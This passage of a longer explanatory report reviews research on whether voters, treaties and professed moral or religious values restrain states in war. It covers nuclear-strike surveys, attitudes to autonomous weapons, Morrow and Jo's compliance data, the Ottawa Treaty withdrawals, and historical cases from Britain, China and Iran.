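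Carpenter and Montgomery also found that over 80 percent of Americans agreed, strongly or somewhat, that civilians should never be the object of attack. In the 2015 sample, 56 percent preferred the nuclear strike. If the two samples represent the same public, at least 36 percent of Americans hold the principle but would make an exception to it. The principle still had some influence, since people who agreed with it were less likely to approve of the attack.

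Its influence also depended on whether anyone brought it up. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, people who had to think about law and ethics before the question about striking the city were much less likely to approve. *Breaking Bad?* (2020), a related paper by the same researchers and a colleague, found that respondents who had just considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than those who answered the legal question first. Considering a war crime as a policy option seems to have blurred people's idea of what the law forbids.

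Political leaders can produce similar shifts on purpose. *Killing Machines* (2025) describes four experiments in a 2020 American survey, during Donald Trump's first term. Conservatives tended to disregard the laws of war more than other respondents, and watching real video clips of Trump could widen the difference.

This is a serious problem for the accountability theory, which treats voters as a check on the leader. If voters' views on killing civilians depend on whether they last heard from a military lawyer or the president, those views are partly shaped by the people voters are supposed to check. Whether voters restrain the leader then depends largely on whether opposition politicians, journalists and officers are willing to speak up for the law during a war.

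Leaders appear to listen to voters. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Policymakers were significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public supported it. This supports that part of the theory, at least in a survey, but in this experiment public opinion weakened restraint. When the public supports an attack, leaders who answer to voters may feel freer to go ahead than leaders who don't.

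### Does the law change voters' minds?

Treaties could help by giving voters a clear rule to defend. Adam Chilton, a legal scholar, tested this with a scenario closer to modern air war than the destruction of a city. *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law* describes an early version, in which American aircraft are bombing rebels who threaten an allied government, and the rebels take shelter in civilians' homes. The president can stop the bombing and let the ally fall, or continue and save the ally but kill civilians. Some respondents also read that failing to distinguish civilians from combatants breaks international norms, or treaties that the United States has signed.

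Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* reports "qualified support" for the view that democracies may comply with the laws of war when they expect reciprocity. That view fits the record on prisoners, but restraint that depends on reciprocity offers little protection to civilians whose own army or rebel movement breaks the rules.

People care more about legal violations when a foreign army commits them. In *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, Lupu and Wallace (2024) surveyed 2,009 Americans, 2,051 French people and 2,198 Britons in 2019. Respondents read about a foreign government fighting an armed opposition group, with each side described as either "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight. They then rated their approval of each side, which Lupu and Wallace converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In the United States, approval of the government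 was 0.57 when it followed the law and 0.42 when it violated it. The corresponding figures were 0.56 and 0.38 in Britain, and 0.52 and 0.43 in France.

These effects are sizable for a one-word change. They did not differ significantly between democratic and autocratic foreign governments, so respondents did not excuse a democracy's violations because of its democratic values. Approval of one side also did not depend on whether its opponent kept the law, whereas Chilton found reciprocity.

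Approval did not always lead to a willingness to act, however. In Britain, 16 percent would support sending forces to help a government that followed the law, compared with 12 percent for one that violated it. Among Americans, the government's conduct did not significantly affect support for intervening on its behalf, but 16 percent would intervene for law-abiding rebels, compared with 8.5 percent for rebels who broke the law.

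In March 2024, Lupu and Wallace ran a harder test on 549 Americans, adding information about American interests and the costs of getting involved. Compliance with the law raised approval of the foreign government more when American interests were high (from about 0.35 to 0.55) than when they were low (from about 0.43 to 0.53). If ordinary people dropped their principles once national interests were at stake, the effect should have been smaller when those interests were high.

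Lupu and Wallace's findings are still not an answer to the Iran experiment, because their respondents lost nothing if a foreign army held its fire. In the Iran scenario, restraint meant that thousands of soldiers from the respondents' own country would die. People can sincerely condemn other countries' war crimes and still accept their own government's. Voters in democracies may therefore do more to restrain foreign forces that need their approval, money or weapons than their own forces.

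### Does opposition to autonomous weapons last?

People who dislike autonomous weapons in general often change their minds when they learn more about how the weapons would perform or whom they would protect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes the most useful recent evidence, an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied the stated risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

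Information about risk affected respondents similarly in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference, though critics had suspected that earlier experiments inflated support by often using terrorists as targets. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries.

The Chinese result is almost the only finding in these surveys that supports the argument from democratic values, and it is weak evidence. The sample includes only one autocracy, so nobody can tell whether China differs because of its regime or because of its history, its news coverage or its confidence in technology. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a weapon that their government is developing. And the Chinese public is not hawkish about every weapon. Horschig notes in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* that Chinese citizens strongly oppose using nuclear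 weapons under any circumstances. But they were answering a general question, and Americans also sound much more restrained when pollsters leave out the 20,000 soldiers.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* used an experiment to examine why Americans object to autonomous weapons, covering three worries: that the weapons might cause accidents, that nobody would be responsible for the harm, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that the weapons made more errors than systems under human control. Opposition based on errors is reasonable, but a government could probably overcome much of it by persuading voters that its weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, whether or not the claim was true.

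The promise of saving soldiers has a similar effect. In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American forces. Carpenter had earlier polled 1,000 Americans without giving them any such scenario, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Fifty-five percent opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40 percent of all respondents who were "strongly" opposed, and 53 percent supported the campaign for a ban. Asked to explain their answers, supporters of the weapons repeatedly cited national self-interest and the need to protect "our troops", according to Good Authority.

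Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about which method gets closer to what people think. Carpenter criticized Horowitz's experiment as biased in favor of the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a plain question about autonomous weapons also picks up opposition from people who are against all weapons, for reasons unrelated to autonomy. The plain question probably measures how people feel before a war, and the experiment probably measures how those feelings might hold up when a government starts making its case.

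### Would voters react the same way in a real war?

People in these experiments were judging a hypothetical war, so none of them had a child in the army marching on Tehran or had to live with having approved two million deaths. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize such research for relying on invented scenarios "stripped of real political stakes and context". They ran their own experiment before the 2016 American presidential election, using Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Montgomery go further and conclude that a majority of Americans would probably oppose targeting civilians in a real-life scenario.

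The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages. The 56 percent who preferred the nuclear strike in the survey don't tell us how many people would support a real one. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports variations on the Iran scenario run since 2019, finds that answers depend heavily on context and personal quirks. The objection is a weaker reason to distrust comparisons between groups. If reminding people of the law lowers support for an attack in a survey, it would probably also lower support in a war, though perhaps by much less.

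Real voters would not necessarily be stricter than survey respondents either. Sagan and Valentino call their experiment a "conservative test" because a story on a screen cannot recreate the urgency and anger of 1945. Polls support this, though they concern only one war and the first was taken after years of fighting. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while in 2015 only 46 percent thought it had been right.

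Real voters also know less than the people in the experiments, who were told how many civilians would die, or which side had broken the law, and had no reason to doubt it. In a war, voters would hear disputed figures and official denials, and AI's role would be especially easy to hide from them. They can't punish a decision they never hear about, even if most of them are as principled as Carpenter and Montgomery believe.

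## Do states keep the laws of war they have signed?

Voters may never learn how their army treats its enemies, but the enemy usually finds out and can respond in kind. A treaty could therefore restrain a state even if its citizens pay little attention. To test this, researchers need to know which rules bound each state in each war and how well the state followed them.

The political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo collected this information for the interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the dataset. Morrow published the main results in a 2007 article and a fuller analysis in a book chapter, *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (2014). The most detailed figures are in drafts of the book, which New York University's Institute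 for International Law and Justice posted for a seminar, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). The regression tables are in a technical companion, Morrow (2016).

### How Morrow and Jo score compliance

Each case in the dataset is one state's conduct toward one enemy on one subject, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. The nine subjects are aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded. For each subject, Morrow and Jo used the treaties, or drafts where states had never agreed on a treaty, to define major and minor violations. They then searched histories and news reports for examples.

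Coders rated how serious and how frequent a state's violations were, each from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two ratings. A score of 1 means no violations, and 16 means major violations so widespread that the rule no longer mattered. They also rated how clearly illegal the violations were, whether the government had ordered them, and how good the evidence was. Morrow groups the scores into four levels of compliance and analyzes declarations of war separately, because a state cannot retaliate against a surprise attack with one of its own.

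Compliance was full in 41 percent of 947 cases, high in 32 percent and low in 21 percent. In the other 6 percent, the state ignored the rules. "High" is a generous label, because it includes states that occasionally committed serious crimes.

States that had ratified the latest treaty on a subject complied fully in 41 percent of cases, and states that had not did so in 40 percent. These similar rates are weak evidence that treaties make no difference, because they combine subjects that differ greatly in how tempting the violations are and in whether a treaty existed at all. No state ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, for example. Morrow therefore ran a regression that controls for the subject, the enemy's conduct, the balance of power and the intensity of the war.

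### What ratification changes

The regression places each case on a continuous scale of violations, where higher numbers mean worse conduct. The band that counts as high compliance is about 1.5 points wide. In the table, zero is the baseline for a state that is not a democracy and has not ratified the treaty. A state again counts as a democracy if its Polity score is at least 7.

| | State has not ratified | Only this state has ratified | Both sides have ratified |
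|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.67 | −0.50 | −1.21 |
| Other state | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved much better than those that had not, even when the enemy had not ratified it. For other states, ratification by their side alone made almost no difference. The standard error of that estimate is 0.175, so the data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction, but an effect as large as the one for democracies is very unlikely. Both kinds of state behaved better when both sides had ratified.

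This is some of the best evidence that a professed respect for law predicts restraint, at least among democracies. But it counts against the idea that democratic norms explain the restraint. Those norms should apply with or without a treaty, yet democracies that had not ratified one committed more violations than other states that had not. Morrow found that aerial bombing accounts for about a third of this excess. Excluding bombing also shrinks the extra effect of ratification on democracies, which is then statistically significant only when better-documented cases are given more weight.

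### How a treaty could restrain an enemy

In Morrow's explanation, two armies could fight within many different sets of limits, and each needs some idea of which limits the other will respect. States write one set down in a treaty and show publicly that they accept it by ratifying. If both sides have ratified, each can expect the other to keep the rules, and both know what counts as breaking them.

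Expectations alone won't stop a state that could win by cheating, so the rules also depend on retaliation. Suppose a state is one battle away from winning a war. Victory is worth 1 to it, and it has a 60 percent chance of winning the battle if it keeps the rules. Using poison gas would raise that chance to 70 percent but lower the state's payoff by 0.02. If it loses the battle, the war continues, which is worth 0.5 to it if neither side has used gas and 0.3 if both now do. Keeping the rules is worth 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80, while using gas is worth 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) − 0.02 = 0.77. The state holds back because it might lose the battle and then suffer a gas attack.

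If the same state starts with an 80 percent chance of winning, keeping the rules is worth 0.90 and using gas 0.91, so it uses gas. A stronger state has less reason to fear retaliation, because the war may end before the enemy can respond. In the data, stronger sides committed more violations, as the model predicts, but the effect was small and largely disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty.

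The evidence for reciprocity is stronger. In over 90 percent of the cases, the two enemies' compliance levels differed by no more than one. After one side's first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days. When both states had ratified the relevant treaty, a state's violations rose roughly twice as strongly with its enemy's. This doesn't prove retaliation, since a brutal battle can lead both armies to commit crimes at once, but Morrow's theory does predict a stronger response between treaty partners.

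A stronger response also makes the treaty's benefit depend more on the enemy's conduct. In Morrow's estimates for clear and deliberate violations, joint ratification is a large advantage when the enemy complies fully, but most or all of that advantage is gone when the enemy ignores the rules.

Unconditional restraint was rare. Among 533 pairings of enemies and areas of law, the IILJ draft lists only 16 in which one side largely kept a rule while the other flouted it. In most of them the restrained side could hardly have retaliated, as with Ethiopia when Italy bombed it in 1935. Morrow counts at most seven as deliberate restraint. Five concern enemy wounded, whom France, Israel and American-led coalitions in Korea and Vietnam treated well although their enemies did not reciprocate. The other two are Belgium's non-use of gas against Germany in the First World War and, less certainly, Syria's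 treatment of civilians in its 1982 war with Israel. The humane treatment of the wounded seems to reflect values, though abusing them would have brought little military advantage.

### Rules that a single soldier can break

Retaliation works badly when neither side can tell what the other has decided to do. If soldiers shoot men who are trying to surrender, the enemy doesn't know whether they acted under orders. Ignoring the killings may invite more, but retaliating may start a cycle of reprisals that neither government wanted. In the Pacific, American troops stopped taking Japanese prisoners after some Japanese soldiers used white flags to lure them into the open. Morrow calls this uncertainty noise and expects it to be greatest where any soldier can break the rule.

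Morrow's ranking of the subjects, from best compliance to worst, broadly fits this. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it, and ship captains and pilots make the decisions that lead to most violations at sea and in the air.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 |
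| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

Compliance was about one full level higher for chemical weapons than for the treatment of civilians, the largest effect Morrow measured. Some of the contrast in the table comes from the coding rules. When Morrow and Jo had no evidence about how one side treated civilians, they assumed occasional violations, but when they found no reports of chemical weapons, they assumed none. Compliance was still lowest for civilians after Morrow dropped the assumed violations. Morrow and Jo also assumed that any state could have made chemical weapons, so a state that had none to use still scores as fully compliant.

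States also broke the rules on chemical weapons when they badly wanted to. Iraq had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons, but used mustard gas against Iran when the war began going badly for Iraq. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that this was legal because the 1899 Hague declaration banned only projectiles that spread gas. Britain and France soon used cylinders too, and in February 1916 France broke the ban on projectiles by firing gas shells.

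### Why treaties did so little for civilians

Valentino and colleagues found no sign that treaties reduced the killing of civilians. Their result and Morrow's can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because they measure different things. Morrow estimates one average effect of ratification across eight areas of the laws of war, so ratification could help prisoners and the wounded, or prevent the use of gas, without saving many civilians. His theory would also predict that treaties fail to protect civilians, since any soldier can harm them and they can't retaliate themselves.

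The two studies also treat bombing differently. Britain belonged to the Hague Conventions when it bombed German cities, so Valentino and colleagues' data count the resulting deaths as evidence against treaties. Morrow treats bombing as a separate category with no treaty in force, so in his data the same raids are evidence of what democracies do when no treaty binds them. Neither choice is wrong, but Morrow's excludes some of the worst things treaty members did from the evidence on whether members comply.

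Morrow's scale also covers violations other than killing. The American internment of Japanese civilians is a major violation in his data, though the purpose was not to kill them. A government could improve its score by ending such practices, even if it killed just as many people.

### Do states sign only what they already mean to keep?

If peaceful states sign treaties and ruthless ones stay out, signatories will behave better than other states even if the treaties have no effect. This selection problem is hard to solve because researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random. Chilton writes that the limitations of observational studies have stalled progress on whether the laws of war change behavior.

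Morrow includes selection in the theory. A government that plans to mistreat prisoners has a reason not to ratify, because ratifying would lead others, including its own soldiers, to expect decent treatment. Japan signed the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners but never ratified it, and later treated prisoners terribly. In the data, signing without ratifying had no significant effect on conduct. Chilton writes in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, that treaties matter in this theory because they reveal what states prefer, without changing it.

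A treaty that only reveals intentions is still useful to someone deciding whom to trust. But selection can't explain everything, because a state's conduct also depended on its enemy. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention and the Soviet Union had not. About 4 percent of Germany's Western prisoners died, compared with 57 percent of its Soviet prisoners, more than three million people. Under Morrow's theory, reciprocity explains the difference, but Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned to conquer and colonize their land. They might well have starved Soviet prisoners whatever Moscow had signed. Either way, Germany's ratification did not predict how it would treat a particular enemy.

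Outsiders can also infer less from ratification once nearly every state has ratified. Chilton points out that 196 states have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and that a state's decision to join becomes less informative as the years pass. The government that ratified may have left power long ago, or may face a threat it never expected.

### The landmine ban under threat

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested treaty promises that European states had made in safer times. Members of the Ottawa Treaty, signed in December 1997, promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. For years, even the major states that never joined, including the United States, China and Russia, largely avoided using mines.

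Five members have now left the convention on anti-personnel mines. Lithuania left at the end of December 2025, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Finland has withdrawn from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (2026), as did Estonia and Latvia. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland followed on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave that convention, and also cited the threat from Russia.

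All five states cited worsening security as their reason for leaving the landmine treaty. *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal* says that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which was not a party to the treaty, and had seen how Russia wages war. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's change of mind mainly to a new assessment of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Political changes in Finland and the United States also contributed.

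Finland has since begun to act on the decision. It plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*).

Ukraine's legal position is less clear. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a law on leaving the treaty on 15 July 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026). But under the treaty, if a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. Ukraine now says it has "suspended" the treaty until the fighting stops. According to Global Rift, Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". This argument is close to Morrow's account of why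 one-sided restraint fails.

The five states that left are all democracies that profess respect for law, and they followed the legal procedure. They gave notice and waited six months instead of secretly making mines, and in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs promises that Finland will keep its other obligations. But respect for legal procedure is different from restraint in the use of a weapon. Finland's democratic institutions did not prevent the withdrawal, which parliament approved by a large majority. Norway also borders Russia and professes much the same values, yet it has stayed in. Its border is far shorter than Finland's, which suggests that exposure to attack mattered more than values.

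Legal withdrawals also make compliance statistics look better. If Finland lays mines in a future war, a dataset like Morrow's would record no violation, because Finland would have no treaty obligation. Anyone who relies on a treaty promise needs to know both how often states break it and how often they withdraw before it becomes inconvenient.

The landmine ban still has 162 members, and it has made returning to mines slower. Finland destroyed its stocks while it was a member, so it now has to wait for new production.

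### What this means for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years. On Morrow's account, such limits would hold best if each side could tell when the other had broken them and that the other's government was responsible. A rule that a person must approve every strike would meet neither condition. The wreckage looks the same whether or not anyone approved the attack, and even if investigators proved that nobody had, the accused government could blame a malfunction or a unit that had changed a setting against orders.

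States would then have to guess whether an enemy was keeping the rule. A government that suspected cheating might remove its own human controls to keep up, even if the enemy had kept the rule. Others who might enforce it, such as allies and trade partners, would have the same problem, because they would also need evidence of a violation.

A treaty could make compliance easier to judge by banning things that outsiders can observe. Inspectors can count launchers or watch a weapon on a test range more easily than they can check who approved a strike. Governments might also keep the software for fully autonomous attacks under central control, as armies do with chemical weapons, so that a violation would suggest a decision by senior leaders. Both measures would work better for large, specialized weapons than for cheap drones that soldiers can modify in the field.

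The wording of the ban would matter too, as Germany's use of gas cylinders at Ypres showed. If a treaty covered only weapons that operate with no human involvement, a state could add an operator who approves every target in a second or two and claim to comply. Morrow expected clearer rules to strengthen retaliation but found little sign of this between treaty partners, perhaps because the data include only ten disputed violations between such states.

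A treaty that nobody could verify might still show which states refuse to accept limits. Chilton suggests that negotiating new treaties, such as on drones, could reveal which restrictions states will accept, and warns that pressing reluctant states to ratify would make their ratification less informative. But a state that means to cheat gives up little by joining an unverifiable ban, since it can expect to get away with it. A state that later changed its mind could also act much faster than Finland, which has to wait until 2028 for its first new mines. Removing the operator from a drone that already flies and finds targets by itself might take only a software update.

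## Do moral and religious self-descriptions match wartime conduct?

A government that calls itself civilized, merciful or God-fearing may be sincere and still apply that value only to people it regards as its own kind. Outsiders can check which enemies a treaty protects by reading its list of members, but they have no such list for a professed value. To test the value fairly, researchers have to establish whom it covers as well as whether the government acts on it.

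### Europeans and their enemies

Earlier studies found that differences of identity between enemies, such as religion, did not predict the killing of civilians. In *A Particular Difference*, Fazal and Greene (2014) argued that those studies had tested the wrong differences. They reasoned that, because European states created the modern laws of war, the difference that should matter is whether a European state is fighting a non-European one. They reran three existing analyses, by Downes, Valentino and colleagues, and Morrow, with a variable for these mixed pairs. Civilian targeting and violations of the laws of war in general were both significantly more likely in mixed pairs than in all other pairs.

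The agreement between the three reruns is weaker support than it seems, because the datasets cover many of the same wars. "European" is also a crude label. The *Appendix* to *Civilized Barbarism*, citing Fazal and Greene, defines it as the states of Europe, including Russia, plus the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel. By that definition, Germany's war against the Soviet Union was between Europeans, so one of the deadliest campaigns against civilians in history goes against the pattern. The variable also describes a pair of enemies without distinguishing which side did the killing, so Japan's abuse of British prisoners would fit the finding as well as any British abuse of Japanese prisoners.

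Colonial wars show a similar pattern. Paul MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* estimates that colonial powers were 46 percentage points more likely to target civilians when the enemy was of a different race. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because only about 20 of the 193 cases involved enemies of the same race. With controls, the odds of targeting civilians were about seven times as high against an enemy of a different race, but the range within two standard errors is 1.4 to almost 40 times. Without controls, the effect was not statistically significant.

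MacDonald's histories of individual wars are more convincing, because they show officials explaining whom their principles covered. Between the world wars, British military writers developed a doctrine of "minimum force", which they traced to the common law and gentlemanly restraint. But the army also held that the force needed would differ greatly between Britain and places overseas, and in Kenya in the 1950s it used this exception to justify mass evictions and killings without trial. In Cyprus in the same decade, British officials decided against collective punishment because it was "inappropriate to use such a tribal method against a more developed people". The *Appendix* records civilian victimization in five of the eight British colonial wars it lists as starting in 1945 or later. The other three include the wars against Greek Cypriots and Zionist militias.

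Britain's wars in South Africa suggest that the doctrine partly restrained soldiers when the enemy was white. In the Boer War, thousands of Boer civilians died in British concentration camps, but officials tried to improve the camps after critics at home protested, the cabinet prohibited expanding bullets, and the army charged three officers with murdering prisoners and civilians. Four years later, colonial forces putting down a Zulu rebellion used expanding bullets without objection, and in two so-called battles they killed every African man they came across.

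Race was not the only thing that mattered, however. In 1846 the Sikhs fought the East India Company in open battle, and its officers praised their courage and exchanged prisoners with them. In 1855 the Santals of Bengal fought as guerrillas, and the Company systematically destroyed their villages. Both enemies were Indian, so the difference in treatment probably came from how they fought.

Lawyers also helped to set the limits. In *Warscapes*, Christiane Wilke describes a debate among American international lawyers after France bombarded Damascus in the 1920s. Elbridge Colby thought that commanders could do as they saw fit against people who did not recognize the laws of war. Quincy Wright, a distinguished scholar, deplored the bombardment but concluded that there was no legal remedy because Syria was not a state. Someone could therefore hold and publicly profess humane values while accepting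 that the law did not protect Syrians.

A country can extend protection to more enemy civilians over time. *Double standards in US warfare* (2009) argues that the United States historically protected some enemy civilians and not others, but had abandoned this double standard by the end of the twentieth century and come to comply with the laws of war. If so, averaging US conduct over the whole century will make the country look more selective than it is now.

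### Does state religion make a difference?

Very few statistical studies examine whether religious states fight with more restraint. The closest, *Government religious preference and intrastate conflict*, covers 113 countries from 1989 to 2015 and concludes that more civilians die in internal conflicts when the government favors religion more. But this was also true of conflicts the state took no part in, such as fighting between militias, so at least some of the extra deaths can't come from the government's own lack of restraint. Perhaps favoring one religion creates grievances that make everyone more violent.

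*Religion and state entanglement and interstate armed conflict initiation, 1990–2010* finds that states more involved in religion are more likely to use military force first. That finding is only about starting wars. Neither study compares how religious and secular armies treated enemy civilians in similar wars, so any answer has to rely mostly on individual cases.

Cases are easy to misread because restraint is common. *Global comparison of civilian targeting by warring actors* found that 61 percent of 226 armed actors fighting between 2002 and 2007 did not target civilians, and that states did no better than other groups after accounting for the scale and length of the conflict. A devout or democratic army that spares civilians is doing what most armed groups do. The most informative cases are therefore those in which restraint put the army at a disadvantage.

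### Roosevelt's appeal and the bombing of cities

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise never to bomb civilians or undefended cities from the air. He said such bombing had "sickened the hearts of every civilized man and woman". Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Two weeks later, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told parliament that Britain would never deliberately attack women and children to spread terror, however far others went.

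For the first eight months of the war, British bombers mostly attacked warships and dropped leaflets. The government allowed raids on German industry east of the Rhine on 15 May 1940, the day after German aircraft destroyed the center of Rotterdam. In February 1942 it told Bomber Command to focus on breaking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. In Germany, the United States officially bombed only military and industrial targets, but on the night of 9 March 1945 its bombers set fire to Tokyo and probably killed more than 80,000 people. By August they had burned more than sixty Japanese cities and dropped two atomic bombs.

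Britain and the United States could defend their bombing under Roosevelt's appeal, because it asked each government to hold back on the understanding that its opponents would do the same. Germany bombed Warsaw within weeks, and Japan had been bombing Chinese cities for years. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), also argues that Britain faced a "supreme emergency" while it stood nearly alone against Nazi Germany and had no other way to strike back. But he thinks this excuse no longer applied well before the heaviest raids. Most of the Germans killed by bombing died when the Allies were already winning, and by 1945 Japan could do almost nothing to American cities.

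The wish to save Allied soldiers, which Downes counts as a form of desperation, fits the later raids better. Technology also mattered. British bombers suffered heavy losses by day, and at night they could rarely find anything smaller than a city. A British review in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. After precise bombing failed, Britain had to choose between bombing cities and giving up its main means of attacking Germany.

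Race may have made it easier to burn Japanese cities, as Fazal and Greene's finding would suggest. It can't be the whole explanation, because Britain did much the same to Hamburg and Dresden.

The United States did keep some of its promises. Roosevelt declared in 1943 that it would not use poison gas unless an enemy used it first, and American forces did not use gas even against Japanese troops in caves and bunkers, where it might have saved many American lives. Fear of German retaliation against Allied cities explains some of this restraint, but that threat ended in May 1945, three months before the war with Japan did. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, also removed Kyoto from the list of targets for the atomic bomb, both because of its cultural importance and because he feared that destroying it would push the Japanese toward the Soviet Union after the war. Neither decision protected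 civilians in the cities that the United States bombed.

### China's defensive tradition

Chinese leaders often describe their country as peaceful by tradition. In 2014 President Xi Jinping said that there is no gene for invading others in Chinese people's blood. Scholars who make this claim argue that Confucianism teaches that virtue and diplomacy are preferable to force, and that war is a last resort for defense.

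In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston compared China's Confucian self-description with the strategy of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). He analyzed seven classic Chinese military texts and the advice that Ming officials gave their emperors about the Mongols. He found two strategic cultures. One used Confucian language, mostly to justify decisions. The other was much harsher and guided strategy. It held that conflict is constant, enemies are a threat by nature, and force works. If the Ming acted on these beliefs, they should have attacked more readily when they were strong and negotiated or defended when they were weak. Johnston found that they broadly did.

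Yuan-kang Wang reached a similar view of Chinese conduct in *Harmony and War* (2011) but explained it by the balance of power and found that culture had very little influence. This is a serious problem for Johnston, because any state might attack when it is strong and defend when it is weak, whatever its culture. Huiyun Feng defended the Confucian account in *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007), which analyzed Communist leaders' statements during China's wars and found their beliefs largely defensive. But public statements are weak evidence against Johnston, who argues that Chinese leaders justify force in defensive language.

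David Kang's *East Asia Before the West* (2010) gives the claim its best support. Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, far fewer than in Europe. He attributes this to shared Confucian ideas about rank and proper conduct. In the same centuries, China fought constantly against the nomads to its north and west, who did not share those ideas. If Kang is right, Confucian values restrained China, but mainly toward other Confucian states. This looks a lot like what Fazal and Greene found for Europeans.

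All four books are mostly about when China goes to war, and a state that fights only in self-defense can still massacre civilians. The record on conduct is mixed. In the 1750s the Qianlong emperor, a Manchu who presented himself to his Chinese subjects as a Confucian ruler, ordered the destruction of the Dzungars, a Mongol people. Most of them were killed, died of smallpox or hunger, or fled. The Communist army had its own moral code, which barred soldiers from taking people's property or mistreating captives. But when the army besieged Changchun in 1948, it did not let starving civilians leave, and more than 100,000 of them died.

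The Communist army came closer to its professed values in the 1962 war with India. After defeating the Indian army, China declared a ceasefire, withdrew from much of the land it had taken and returned its prisoners. It also had practical reasons to stop, because winter was about to close its supply routes and the United States had begun to arm India. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam in what it called a "self-defensive counterattack", and its troops wrecked border towns as they withdrew.

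Statistics can't answer this question, partly because the results depend on which wars researchers include. MacDonald's colonial dataset covers only wars that European states and other great powers fought outside Europe, and the *Appendix* lists China's subjugation of Tibet among the wars he left out. Comparisons based on that data therefore cover Western colonial violence in detail but include almost nothing about China's.

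### Iran's rulings against chemical and nuclear weapons

Iran has made the most specific religious promise of the four. Iranian officials say that Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the 1979 revolution, refused to allow chemical weapons during the war with Iraq because Islam forbids them. His successor, Ali Khamenei, extended the prohibition to nuclear weapons. In 2005 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, that Khamenei had issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against producing, stockpiling or using them.

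The war with Iraq was a severe test of the ruling on chemical weapons. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents for years, causing tens of thousands of Iranian casualties, and other governments did little to stop it. Since reciprocity explains much of Morrow's data, we would expect Iran to respond with gas of its own.

Whether Iran used gas during its war with Iraq remains disputed. United Nations investigators confirmed Iraqi use several times but never confirmed Iranian use. They did find Iraqi soldiers with gas injuries, but Iraq's own weapons could have caused these if the wind changed. Some American officials blamed Iran for at least part of the 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. In *A Poisonous Affair* (2007), Joost Hiltermann held Iraq responsible for the attack and found no convincing proof that Iran had used gas during the war.

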